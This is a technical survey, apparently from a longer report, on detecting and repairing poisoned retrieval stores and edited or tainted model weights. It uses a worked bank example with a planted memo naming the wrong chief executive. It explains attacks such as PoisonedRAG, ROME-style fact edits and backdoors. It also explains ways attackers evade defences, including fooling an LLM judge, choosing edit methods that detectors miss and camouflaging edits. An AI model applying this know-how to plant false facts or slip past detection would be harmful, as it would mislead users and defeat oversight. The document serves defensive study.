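The first four rows involve fairly similar amounts of text but have very different results. About half a million tokens reliably gave a 13B model a backdoor, while a similar amount shifted a much smaller model's preference between Boeing and Airbus by only 11 points. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it fits the idea that competing text explains the different results. Many ordinary pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, while no other text shows what should follow a made-up trigger.

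This is why the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to a well-known fact. Text meant to make a model name Marseille as the capital of France would compete with every page in the corpus that connects France's government with Paris. Churina and colleagues overturned that fact with less text per fact than any other experiment in the table, but only because they had left those pages out.

An update can accidentally leave out sentences that state older facts. A corpus of last month's news may contain few of them, because journalists assume their readers already know these facts. The update then has little text to reinforce what the model learned in its original training against even a modest number of false pages. Mixing some of the older corpus into the update would bring back true statements to counter the false ones.

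Norvane is an easier target than Paris, since few pages mention who runs it. But the attacker can't see how many of those pages the developer has collected, so he can't work out how many of his own he needs. Even if he changes the pretrained model, the developer's post-training may weaken the effect.

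## Finding and removing poisoned documents

A poisoned memo in the bank's document store is ordinary text, so anyone with the right permissions can delete it once someone has found it. Finding it is harder, because it looks like the other 200,000 files. The bank can try to keep such texts from affecting answers, or wait for a wrong answer and trace its cause.

### Filters and bigger searches

A perplexity filter discards retrieved texts that read oddly. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of n words:

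perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Normal prose scores low and strings of random characters score very high. The operator measures a sample of honest texts, sets a threshold and removes any document that scores above it. This can catch documents that attackers have garbled to make them rank higher. But a plain false statement passes, because the false "Hale runs Norvane" is no odder than the true "Ruiz runs Norvane".

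In query rewriting, a model rewords the question before the search, in the hope that a text written for the expected wording will rank lower. Zou and colleagues tested reworded questions and found that they made only a small difference.

The operator can also retrieve more texts, so that clean ones dilute the poisoned ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared this with other defences. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question. The table shows the attack success rates against GPT-4o-mini. The first row is 100% because they kept only questions on which the attack had worked, 50 from each collection.

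| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (five texts retrieved) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% | 64% | 62% |
| Retrieve 10 texts | 84% | 82% | 72% |
| Retrieve 50 texts | 72% | 82% | 56% |
| RobustRAG | 50% | 80% | 38% |

The filter's threshold was higher than the perplexity of 90% of the sampled clean texts. Against the version of PoisonedRAG that automatically adjusts its opening words, the filter cut the attack's success rate to zero on MS-MARCO but didn't help at all on Natural Questions. In a related test on MS-MARCO, it flagged all the poisoned texts but also 72% of the clean ones.

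Retrieving 50 texts reduced the attack's success rate surprisingly little, given that at most a tenth of them were poisoned. The rate on HotpotQA was twice what Zou and colleagues measured with the same number of texts, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues began with questions on which the attack had already succeeded.

### Answering from each text separately

RobustRAG, the last defence in the table, has the model read each retrieved text separately, so that a poisoned one can't influence how it reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions.

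In the first, the software divides the retrieved passages into small groups, or leaves each on its own, and has the model answer the question from each group separately. It extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It then drops the rare keywords and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest, without showing it the passages again. Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves ten passages and answers from each one separately. Three answers name Ruiz, one names Hale and six say "I don't know". If a keyword must appear in at least two answers, the software keeps only "Ruiz".

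The second version combines the answers as the model writes them. At every step, the model computes probabilities for the next word separately for each group of passages, and the software adds them up. No probability can exceed 1, so a single poisoned group can add at most 1 to the total for "Hale", however persuasive its text.

These limits let Xiang and colleagues prove, for some questions, that the answer will stay right whatever a poisoned passage contains. In most of their tests, the attacker controlled one passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the proof held for 38% of all questions. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guarantees. In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The models were Mistral-7B,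 Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier.

The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues planted five texts and retrieved five, which explains why RobustRAG did so much worse in their table. A private store can fail this condition with far less poison. If the bank has only one file identifying who runs Norvane, a single planted memo naming Hale is enough for a tie.

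RobustRAG should do better against CorruptRAG, the attack that plants one text describing the right answer as outdated, because the model reads that text separately from the passages it is meant to undermine. This is an inference from the design, since Xiang and colleagues' tests predate the attack. RobustRAG's vote would also reject the first accurate memo about a real change of chief executive, because passages naming the previous one would outnumber it.

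According to Xu and colleagues, few defences have faced attackers who know how the defence works. RobustRAG is one of the exceptions.

### RAGForensics

All these defences leave the poisoned text in the store, where it can mislead the next person. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four act mainly on the stored collection. Two record where documents come from, and the other two trace wrong answers to the texts that caused them.

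Zhang and colleagues built the first such traceback system, RAGForensics. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer, for example by clicking a feedback button. Given the question and the answer "Hale", it works as follows:

1. Retrieve the top k texts for the question.
2. Show a language model, acting as judge, the question, the reported answer and one text at a time. Ask whether the text pushes the reader towards that answer.
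3. Set aside each text that gets a yes, and count the others as honest.
4. Search again without the texts set aside, and repeat until k honest texts have turned up.

Suppose an attacker has uploaded six memos naming Hale and k is five. The first search returns five of the memos, and the judge sets them all aside. The second returns the sixth memo and four honest texts, and the judge sets the memo aside. The third returns five honest texts, so the process stops. Checking only the original top five would have missed the sixth memo, which would then have moved into the top five and produced the same wrong answer.

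The judge is prompted to ignore its own knowledge and whether the text is true, so it can decide whether a memo supports "Hale" without knowing who runs Norvane. The prompt also calls for a short explanation before the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. They used 50 reported errors for each attack on each of the three collections. RAGForensics missed between 0% and 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the unpoisoned ones. A simpler method, asking the answering model which texts it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts. Planting up to 40 poisoned texts per question had little effect on RAGForensics's performance.

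RAGForensics was then tested against an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and tried two ways of fooling the judge. One adds a sentence to the poisoned text claiming that the text will lead to the correct answer. The other inserts the correct answer to make the text look genuine. RAGForensics missed at most 2.3% of the poisoned texts with the first method and 4.7% with the second. The tricks also weakened some of the attacks, whose success rates without a defence ranged from 40% to 98%.

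Attackers have other tricks besides those two. Later the same year, several of the same researchers reported that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a text and the answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement called RAGOrigin.

RAGOrigin ranks the texts by similarity to the question and takes them in batches of k. It has the model answer from each batch and stops once half the batches no longer produce the reported answer. If the first two batches produce "Hale" and the next two don't, it examines the texts in those four batches. It then scores each text on three measures:

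- how similar the text's vector is to the question's
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how probable the text makes the wrong answer

The software puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them and divides the texts into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average score as poisoned. This avoids a fixed threshold, and an attacker would have to manipulate all three measures at once. But because the software always makes two clusters, it will nearly always label some texts as poisoned, even if nobody has poisoned anything. The operator therefore has to establish separately that a planted text caused the error.

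### Poison or an ordinary mistake

A model can also give a wrong answer because of something it learned in training. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues remove the texts that RAGForensics flagged and ask the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it.

If RAGForensics misses a poisoned text, the wrong answer may return and the bank will blame the model. If the wrong answer disappears when the bank removes a document, that doesn't prove an attack either. The document could be an old memo naming Ruiz's predecessor, which was correct when written.

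RAGForensics also needs a specific wrong answer to search for. If an attacker plants texts that produce random errors, the reported answer may be of little help in identifying which texts were responsible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't trace such attacks.

False reports are also a danger because the judge never checks whether the reported answer is wrong. Someone who repeatedly reported "Ruiz" as an error could get the system to flag every legitimate document that names him. Both traceback papers assume that users report honestly. If a bank deleted flagged texts automatically, anyone with a feedback button could use false reports to remove legitimate documents.

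### Down to the sentence

Sometimes the falsehood is one sentence in a long, useful document. If an attacker has changed a line in a credit report on Norvane, removing the whole passage also removes the accurate figures around it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which tries to find the exact words responsible.

The system logs every question, the passages retrieved, the full prompt and the answer. When someone reports an error, it looks for the highest-ranked passage containing the wrong answer, hides those words and runs the model again. If the error persists, it hides whole passages one at a time to find the one that matters most. It does the same with the sentences in that passage, then with phrases. Finally, it keeps halving the phrase that matters most to find the shortest text whose removal stops the error. To limit extra model calls, it tests at most five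 passages, five sentences and 12 phrases per round.

Cui and Liu scored the result by comparing the characters marked with those the attacker had planted. The F1 score combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of marked characters that were planted, and R is the share of planted characters that the system marked. If an attacker plants 60 characters and the system marks 50 of them plus 10 that were not planted, P and R are both 50/60 and F1 is 0.83.

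Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. The table gives the range of average scores across the five attacks. The last row shows RAGForensics after they adapted it to pick out a short quotation, and covers only the four open models.

| Method | F1, Natural Questions | F1, MS-MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAGCharacter | 0.86–0.98 | 0.69–0.96 |
| RAGForensics, whole passages | 0.03–0.14 | 0.10–0.34 |
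| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |

RAGForensics would score low in the middle row even if it picked the right passages, because it marks whole passages and most of the characters in them are harmless. The last row is the fairer comparison, and RAGCharacter still did clearly better there.

RAGCharacter begins by searching for the words of the false answer, so it has an advantage when the planted text states that answer outright. Cui and Liu acknowledge this and note that poison spread over several sentences or passages may be harder to trace. They ran every test on the logged prompt and didn't check what happens after an operator edits the document and searches again, when the passage may have a different vector and compete with different texts.

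Some models give fewer wrong answers to trace. In the same experiments, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the poisoned questions and gave a traceable planted answer to only 3% to 10%. Gemma 3, a small open model, gave a traceable planted answer 82% to 93% of the time on Natural Questions. A refusal spares the loan officer a false answer, but she still doesn't learn who runs Norvane, and she may not think to report the refusal as a sign of tampering.

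### Screening before anyone complains

Traceback can't start until someone notices a mistake, and a loan officer who has never heard of Ruiz has no reason to question "Hale". *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which checks retrieved texts before the model answers and needs neither a complaint nor a suspected answer.

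TRACE measures how strongly each token in a retrieved text affects what the model would write next:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x) ‖

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers representing one token, x is the whole text and y is the opening phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much a tiny change to xᵢ would alter the probability of y. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each text, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several texts. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining word or phrase as y, and raises an alarm if the same influential words again recur across the texts. The name "Hale" should be unusually influential in all five memos written to promote it.

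At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of poisoned sets of texts on three small open models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took just over a second per question and RAGForensics took about nine. This comparison excludes false alarms, which are TRACE's main weakness. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions.

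That rate is too high for a system that must check every question. Suppose the bank's staff ask 100,000 questions and one in 1,000 retrieves poisoned texts. TRACE would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks but also raise roughly 13,100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen for further checks rather than as an automatic block.

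TRACE raises more false alarms when several unpoisoned passages agree. On 17 questions for which at least three such passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The sample is small, but the reason is fairly clear. Five accurate reports that all name Ruiz also repeat one influential name, and TRACE can't distinguish that from agreement among poisoned passages. It also isn't designed to catch attacks that plant a single text, such as CorruptRAG.

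The calculation requires access to the model's weights. A bank that uses a closed model through a provider would have to run it on an open model, which might react to different words.

### Cleaning the store

Once the bank confirms that a memo is false, it has to remove every copy the assistant could retrieve. Deleting the original file may leave its passages and vectors in the search index, so the bank must delete those entries or rebuild the index. If the store copies files from a mailbox or shared folder every night, the memo will return unless someone removes it there too.

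The false claim may also have spread to other texts. The system may have saved its answer to reuse when someone repeats the question. An employee may have filed a summary that names Hale, or the assistant may have stored the name in its memory. RAGForensics could flag the summary if a search retrieved it, but a saved answer can reach the user without any search. The bank should clear saved answers about Norvane and search its other stores for Hale's name.

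The bank should next deal with the memo's source. If the memo came from an employee's account, the bank should suspend the account's upload rights and check everything else it uploaded, though someone may have stolen the password. If it came from an outside feed, the bank should disconnect the feed before cleaning up, or more poisoned texts may arrive during the cleanup. If the source has supplied thousands of files, it may be quicker to restore a trusted copy of the store and add back the later files that pass a check.

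Removing poisoned texts doesn't always restore the right answer. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, the system stopped giving the planted answers on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and gave them only 6% to 12% of the time on HotpotQA. But it answered only 40% to 56% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO, presumably because the remaining texts often lacked the answer.

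Adding a correct text for each reported question raised accuracy to between 96% and 100%. Each added text carried a special marker labelling it as the latest information, and the operator instructed the model to rely on text with that marker. The high score is unsurprising, because the operator had supplied the answers to the test questions. The marker also creates a new risk, because an attacker who learned it could put it in his own memo, and the model would then be under instructions to favour the memo over genuine files.

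### Texts that stay and texts that go

RAGForensics cleans the results for one reported question at a time. If the attacker has also planted texts about Norvane's debts, investigating a report about its chief executive may not uncover them. Xu and colleagues found only two defences that deal with attacks on whole subjects or unknown future questions, and both protect private data rather than the accuracy of answers. The bank can partly reduce the risk of missing other planted texts by searching the whole store for "Hale" and reviewing other files from the same source, but neither step will find a different false claim planted from another account.

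Every investigation also risks removing legitimate documents. When k is five, RAGForensics examines at least five legitimate texts per question. At its worst measured error rate, 2.7%, it would wrongly flag about one of them for every seven or eight questions investigated. Losing a file does little harm if dozens of others contain the same fact, but a great deal if it was the only one that named Ruiz. The bank can move flagged texts to a quarantine folder outside the search index, so that they can't affect answers while an employee checks them, and then restore any legitimate ones.

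## Detecting and undoing a weight edit

How hard it is to find and undo a weight edit depends mainly on whether the investigator has a trusted copy of the model.

### Checking the file

Suppose the bank's technicians suspect the model file that names Hale as head of Norvane. The quickest check is to compare its hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, with the hash of the genuine model, if the developer has published one. If the two match, the file is the one the developer published. A mismatch shows that the file is different but not how different, because altering one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

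People also change models for good reasons. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights for a new task, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. All three change the hash, whether or not someone has also planted a false fact. The bank could check a quantised model by quantising the genuine one with the same software and settings and comparing the results. It can't easily check a model that someone else has fine-tuned this way, because it would need the same data and settings, and even then repeating the training often produces different weights.

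An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published hash. Digital signatures address this problem. In a typical model-signing scheme, the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed exactly those files. If someone took over an abandoned account name and uploaded altered files, they would fail this check because he wouldn't have the previous owner's key.

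A signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the model's answers are true. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI". If an engineer edits the weights before release, the developer's signature will cover the edit. The bank also has to check every file it loads, since an adapter can add a false fact to a genuine model.

### Subtracting a trusted copy

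If the technicians have a trusted copy, they can subtract its weights from those in the suspect file. In the earlier toy edit, the original matrix was the identity and the edited one had rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Subtraction leaves rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both are multiples of (1, 0), Norvane's key, so the difference shows both where the edit is and which subject it concerns.

A single ROME edit to a real model would change only one matrix, and the difference would have rank one. Each row of the difference would be a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, where k\* is the edited subject's key and C describes the directions that keys usually take. Multiplying by C gives the direction of k\*. The technicians could then run the model on a list of company names and look for the one whose key points in that direction.

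*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports high success rates in recovering edited information from the difference between two versions of a model. It treats this mainly as a privacy risk, since developers use editing to remove personal data. It also suggests that regulators could use the method to check whether an update contains only the corrections its publisher claims.

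Comparing overall weight statistics isn't enough to detect an edit. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes an attack that edits a retriever, and finds that the edited layers have almost the same distribution of weights as the clean ones. Changing a few weights, or many weights slightly, barely affects statistics computed over millions of them.

Legitimate fine-tuning makes the difference harder to interpret, because it changes weights throughout the model. Language models can help somewhat. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra a base model and two adapters as plain text and asking which adapter was malicious. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 14 right, no better than chance. Neither model described the malicious behaviour, so a correct choice wouldn't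 have told the bank what to fix.

Undoing the edit is simple if the bank can go back to the trusted copy. If the bank has since trained the edited model on its own documents, going back would lose that training. It could instead find the difference in weights between the file it first downloaded and the trusted copy, then subtract that difference from its current model. This would probably remove most of the edit, though later training may have adjusted other weights in response to the edit.

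### Testing one fact at a time

The bank may have no suitable copy, for example if it downloaded a specialised model whose uploader never released an earlier version. The technicians then have to look for signs of editing in the suspect model itself.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that judges whether an individual fact has been edited. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's final internal state and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained the classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then tested it on other facts. The table gives F1 scores, as for RAGCharacter earlier, but counting facts instead of characters. The editing methods MEND and MALMEN train a second network to calculate the weight changes.

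| Editing method | F1, across two models and two datasets |
|---|---:|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
| No edit (control) | 46–50% |

ROME edits are easier to spot partly because they make the model give planted answers an unusually high probability. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5% and ROME's planted answers 87%. This sign was much weaker in Llama 3.2. Planted answers were still more probable than the originals, but both averages were well under 0.1%.

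The technicians can train the classifier without known edits from the suspect model by editing a public base model themselves and training on the results. A classifier trained this way on GPT-2 XL scored 97% on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL itself and 95% on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version. When the training edits also came from a different dataset, ROME scores dropped to between 83% and 91%, and one MALMEN score fell to 7%.

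The classifier has two more serious limitations. It was trained and tested on the same editing method each time, and a defender usually won't know which method the attacker used. She must also supply the facts to check, so she has to think to ask about Norvane's chief executive.

Checking thousands of facts would produce many false alarms. If half the test facts were unedited, as in training, the published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of unedited facts when looking for ROME edits. At that rate, checking 1,000 facts about the bank's borrowers would raise roughly 14 to 87 false alarms. A correct alarm shows only that someone edited the fact, and the edit may have been an honest update.

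*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs no training examples. It repeats a question, keeping the text the same but dividing it into tokens in unusual ways. An edit fitted to the usual division may not affect the others, so the old answer can reappear. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, the method detected changed facts with an average F1 of 84%. The original answer was among its top five candidates 74.5% of the time.

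This method could help the bank recover "Ruiz" after an edit has replaced it with "Hale", but it still needs a question to start from. Baser and colleagues present it as an attack because it can also recover personal information that a developer has tried to remove.

### Reading the planted answer from the matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed EditScope to work out the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without a list of suspect facts.

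The method trains the model on 600 edited matrices, each containing one known false fact. It inserts each matrix into the model in turn and always feeds in the same five meaningless tokens. It then adjusts one layer, leaving the edited matrix fixed, until the model produces the answer planted in each matrix. Because the input never changes, the model can get the planted answer only from the matrix. After training, investigators insert the suspect matrix and read the output.

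EditScope identified the planted answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits on four models, and for 89% to nearly 100% of edits made with an improved version of ROME. Its accuracy was 85% to nearly 100% on kinds of fact it hadn't seen in training.

The output would be "Hale", not "Norvane". A separate classifier predicts the relation, such as employer or birthplace. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3 8B, where guessing would score about 4%. The bank could then search its own records for Hale's name to find which company the edit concerned.

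Using EditScope also requires knowing which matrix to examine. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit makes the rows of the altered matrix much more alike, so that matrix stands out from the others. But in Llama 3, the edit did not make the rows significantly more alike.

Youssef and colleagues say their method doesn't need the original weights. That is true when it examines a suspect matrix, but their 600 practice matrices came from editing the clean model. A defender who has the clean model could usually subtract its weights from the suspect model's instead. A defender without it would have to practise on a related public model or make further edits to the suspect one, and the main experiments don't test either approach.

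### Removing the largest components

Youssef and colleagues also tried to reverse edits, using a method that needs no training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one components:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ and scaled by a singular value σ. The components are ordered from largest σ to smallest. A ROME edit adds one rank-one matrix with a large singular value, so much of the edit should end up in the first few components. The repair removes the first k components and keeps the rest.

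A toy case shows what removing the strongest component can and can't do. Suppose the original matrix is the identity, and an edit adds 9 in the direction of Norvane's key. The edited matrix is diag(10, 1), with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its strongest component has a singular value of 10, and removing it leaves diag(0, 1).

| Matrix | Value returned for Norvane | Value returned for an unrelated company |
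|---|---|---|
| Original, diag(1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Edited, diag(10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Strongest component removed, diag(0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The repair removes the planted 9 but also the original 1, because both were in the same component. The technicians can't tell from the edited matrix alone how much of the 10 was planted. With a trusted copy of the original matrix, they could subtract the identity, find the 9 and remove only that.

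A weaker edit may not be in the strongest component. If the original matrix were diag(1, 3) and the edit added 1 to the first entry, the edited matrix would be diag(2, 3). Removing its strongest component would leave diag(2, 0), which keeps the edit and erases the information about the other company.

### How often the old answer returns

The table shows the results when Youssef and colleagues used this repair on 310 ROME edits. The original answer counts as recovered if the model's next token matches the one it gave before the edit.

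| Model | Original answer recovered, k = 1 | Original answer recovered, best k | Best k | Planted answer remaining at best k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

One component held most of the edit on GPT-2 XL, but the edit was spread over several on the other models, so the repair had to remove more. The researchers found the best k, the number of components to remove, by checking against the original answers. A defender wouldn't have those answers, but removing 15 components worked nearly as well as the best k on all four models.

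The repair usually removed the planted answer more often than it restored the original. For example, Llama 3 first gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian. An edit changed the answer to Belgian, and the repair changed it to American. In the bank's case, the repaired model might stop naming Hale and name someone else who has never run Norvane.

The repair brought the models' probabilities much closer to their original values on the edited questions. Llama 3 scored about as well on six general benchmarks after the repair as before it, though such tests can miss damage to a few facts.

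### Why the truth can come back at all

In the toy case, removing the edit left nothing of Norvane's original value. Real models recover more, probably because they store a fact in more than one matrix. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which attention in later layers picks up and which overwhelms the original answer.

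Researchers trained a single mask on thousands of edits, then applied it to facts it hadn't seen. The mask is a pattern of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in an edited matrix. Switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in a matrix made the original answer more probable than the planted one for 68% to 82% of the unseen facts. When the researchers kept the mask in place while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

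This also helps explain why an edited model may name Hale as Norvane's chief executive but give Ruiz's university when asked where the chief executive studied. The edit changes the answer to the direct question but leaves much of what the model learned about Ruiz in place.

As a repair, the mask has the same drawback as EditScope, because training it requires the clean model. It can also raise perplexity on ordinary text. On Llama 3.2, a MEMIT edit raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it to 12.5. Keeping the mask in place wouldn't stop an attacker who has the file, because he could remove the mask before editing.

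### Other editing methods

Most of these results concern ROME, but Youssef and colleagues also tested EditScope and the repair on MEND, which changes six matrices, and on MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which each change five. For these methods, the repair removed components from every changed matrix.

| Method and model | EditScope names the planted answer | Original answer recovered, best k | Components removed per matrix |
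|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | over 99% | over 70% | 1 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 55% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 3% | 64% | 2,162 |

AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's other knowledge hardly uses. This is meant to avoid side effects, but it also makes the planted answer less prominent in the weights. EditScope almost always failed on these edits.

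The repair still recovered many original answers, but its best result came from removing far more components. The altered matrices in Llama 3 8B have at most 4,096 components each, so this meant removing more than half of them. The benchmark test used ROME edits and removed only 15 components, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would still work well after such a large removal.

Repairing many edits at once was harder than repairing a single edit with MEMIT, but not with AlphaEdit. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best recovery on Qwen2.5 fell to 47%. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the best recovery was 81% on GPT-2 XL and 63% on Llama 3, about the same as for single edits.

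### Why EditRisk-Bench is more pessimistic

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao and colleagues conclude that current defences are limited. Their classifier, similar to the one in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but they found it needed training for each editing method and didn't generalise well to new ones. They also describe weight edits as hard to reverse without the original model.

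The detection results mostly agree. High scores come from experiments in which the defender knows the attacker's method and has many examples of it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* lists unknown editing methods as a limitation, and EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit points to the same problem. Mao and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't have this knowledge, which is closer to what the bank would face.

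The disagreement about reversal has a different cause. Mao and colleagues tested reversal only for false facts placed in a prompt, which they tried to counter with further prompting. They claim that weight edits are hard to reverse, but they didn't test singular-value reversal on such edits, so they have no result that contradicts Youssef and colleagues' figures of 80% and 94.5%.

Their claim is nevertheless reasonable if "reverse" means restoring the model. Youssef and colleagues worked with known matrices and mostly single ROME edits, and they still failed to recover more than a third of the original answers on Qwen2.5. An attempt only to stop the model from saying "Hale" is much more likely to succeed. Independent tests would help settle the matter, since Youssef is an author of both the repair method and the mask.

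If the bank finds an edit, replacing the model is usually better than repairing it. An attacker who planted one false fact may have planted others, and stopping the model from naming Hale doesn't make the rest of the file trustworthy. Repair makes more sense when the model has had valuable training that nobody can repeat.

### Attackers who hide the edit

The classifier, EditScope and singular-value tests used edits made by people who weren't trying to evade detection. An attacker could choose AlphaEdit because EditScope can't read edits made with it, or run the published detectors on his own file and keep changing the edit until none of them detected it.

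*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* comes closest to testing a deliberately hidden edit. It proposes a camouflage step that misleads anyone who analyses the difference between two versions of a model, and reports that the edit still works. The step is meant for developers protecting deleted personal data, but a malicious editor could use it too. Camouflage may hide which subject was edited, but the edited file still won't match a trusted copy of the original, so a hash would show a change and restoring the original would remove the edit.

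Baser and colleagues tested whether an editor could block their method by including unusual token divisions in the edit. This made the old answer harder to recover, but it also changed more of the model's answers to neighbouring questions. Fine-tuning suppressed the old answer more effectively than editing did, but it disturbed other facts much more. An attacker can therefore make the change harder to detect with this method, but someone who knows Norvane well may then notice more mistakes.

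Questioning a model is unlikely to expose a backdoor, since the investigator doesn't know the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested whether backdoors that reprogram dormant neurons can be detected without a clean copy of the model for comparison. The researchers had two language models inspect the weights of 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, with the option of running them. Astra, one of the two auditors, found more of the edits than the other but declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean checkpoint. An audit like that might catch a malicious file, but it could rarely show that a file was safe to use.

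## Detecting and repairing a model trained on tainted text

Subtracting a trusted copy's weights from a suspect model's weights can expose a weight edit, but it reveals little after continued pretraining. Suppose a developer continues training a model on 50 billion tokens of recent text, including 15 pages that falsely name Hale as head of Norvane. If each false page is 400 tokens long, the 15 pages make up 0.000012% of the text. The other pages also change every weight, so the difference between the old and new models combines the effects of all the pages.

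Narrower training may be easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports traces of such training in a model's internal states. But an update on 50 billion tokens of mixed text isn't narrow, so 15 corrupted pages in it would probably leave much fainter traces. The developer has to look for the corruption in other ways.

| Method | What it needs | Where researchers have tried it |
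|---|---|---|
| Test the same facts at every checkpoint | Facts with right and wrong answers; the checkpoints | Language models up to 7B |
| Compare answers before and after the update | The previous model; many questions | Language models up to 8B |
| Scan for backdoor triggers | The weights | Language models, mostly with fixed triggers |
| Influence functions | The weights, the training text and a bad answer | Language models, with weak results on facts |
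| Δ-Influence | The same | Image classifiers only |

### Testing the same facts at every checkpoint

The developer can write a list of questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculate the log-likelihood difference (ΔLL) between the two answers at each checkpoint. If ΔLL for Ruiz against Hale fell from 1.79 to 0.5, the model would still answer "Ruiz", but the drop would alert the developer to possible corruption.

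Churina and colleagues followed their 52 facts through training in this way. Their results suggest testing often, since the right answer could go from slightly ahead to far behind in about 1,000 steps. They also suggest checking each fact separately, because when 10% of the texts were false, the average score still clearly favoured the right answers and hid the questions where the false answer scored higher.

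The wording of a question also affects whether a test detects corruption. One corrupted model answered direct and true-or-false questions by saying that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When asked for a yes or no, or for an answer in a structured data format, it often gave a long or garbled reply. A test that used only those two formats could have missed the planted answer.

Testing takes little compute. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Checking 10,000 facts at 50 checkpoints, with two answers per fact and 50 tokens per answer, would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.03% of the compute used for the update.

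Choosing which facts to check is the hard part. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted most and specialised ones least, but that may not hold in a real update, where other text supports the common facts. An obscure company like Norvane is the easier target, and it may not be on the developer's list.

### Comparing answers before and after

The developer could instead ask the old and new models a very large set of questions and examine the answers that differ. Software can generate the questions from a list of companies, and nobody has to supply the right answers in advance.

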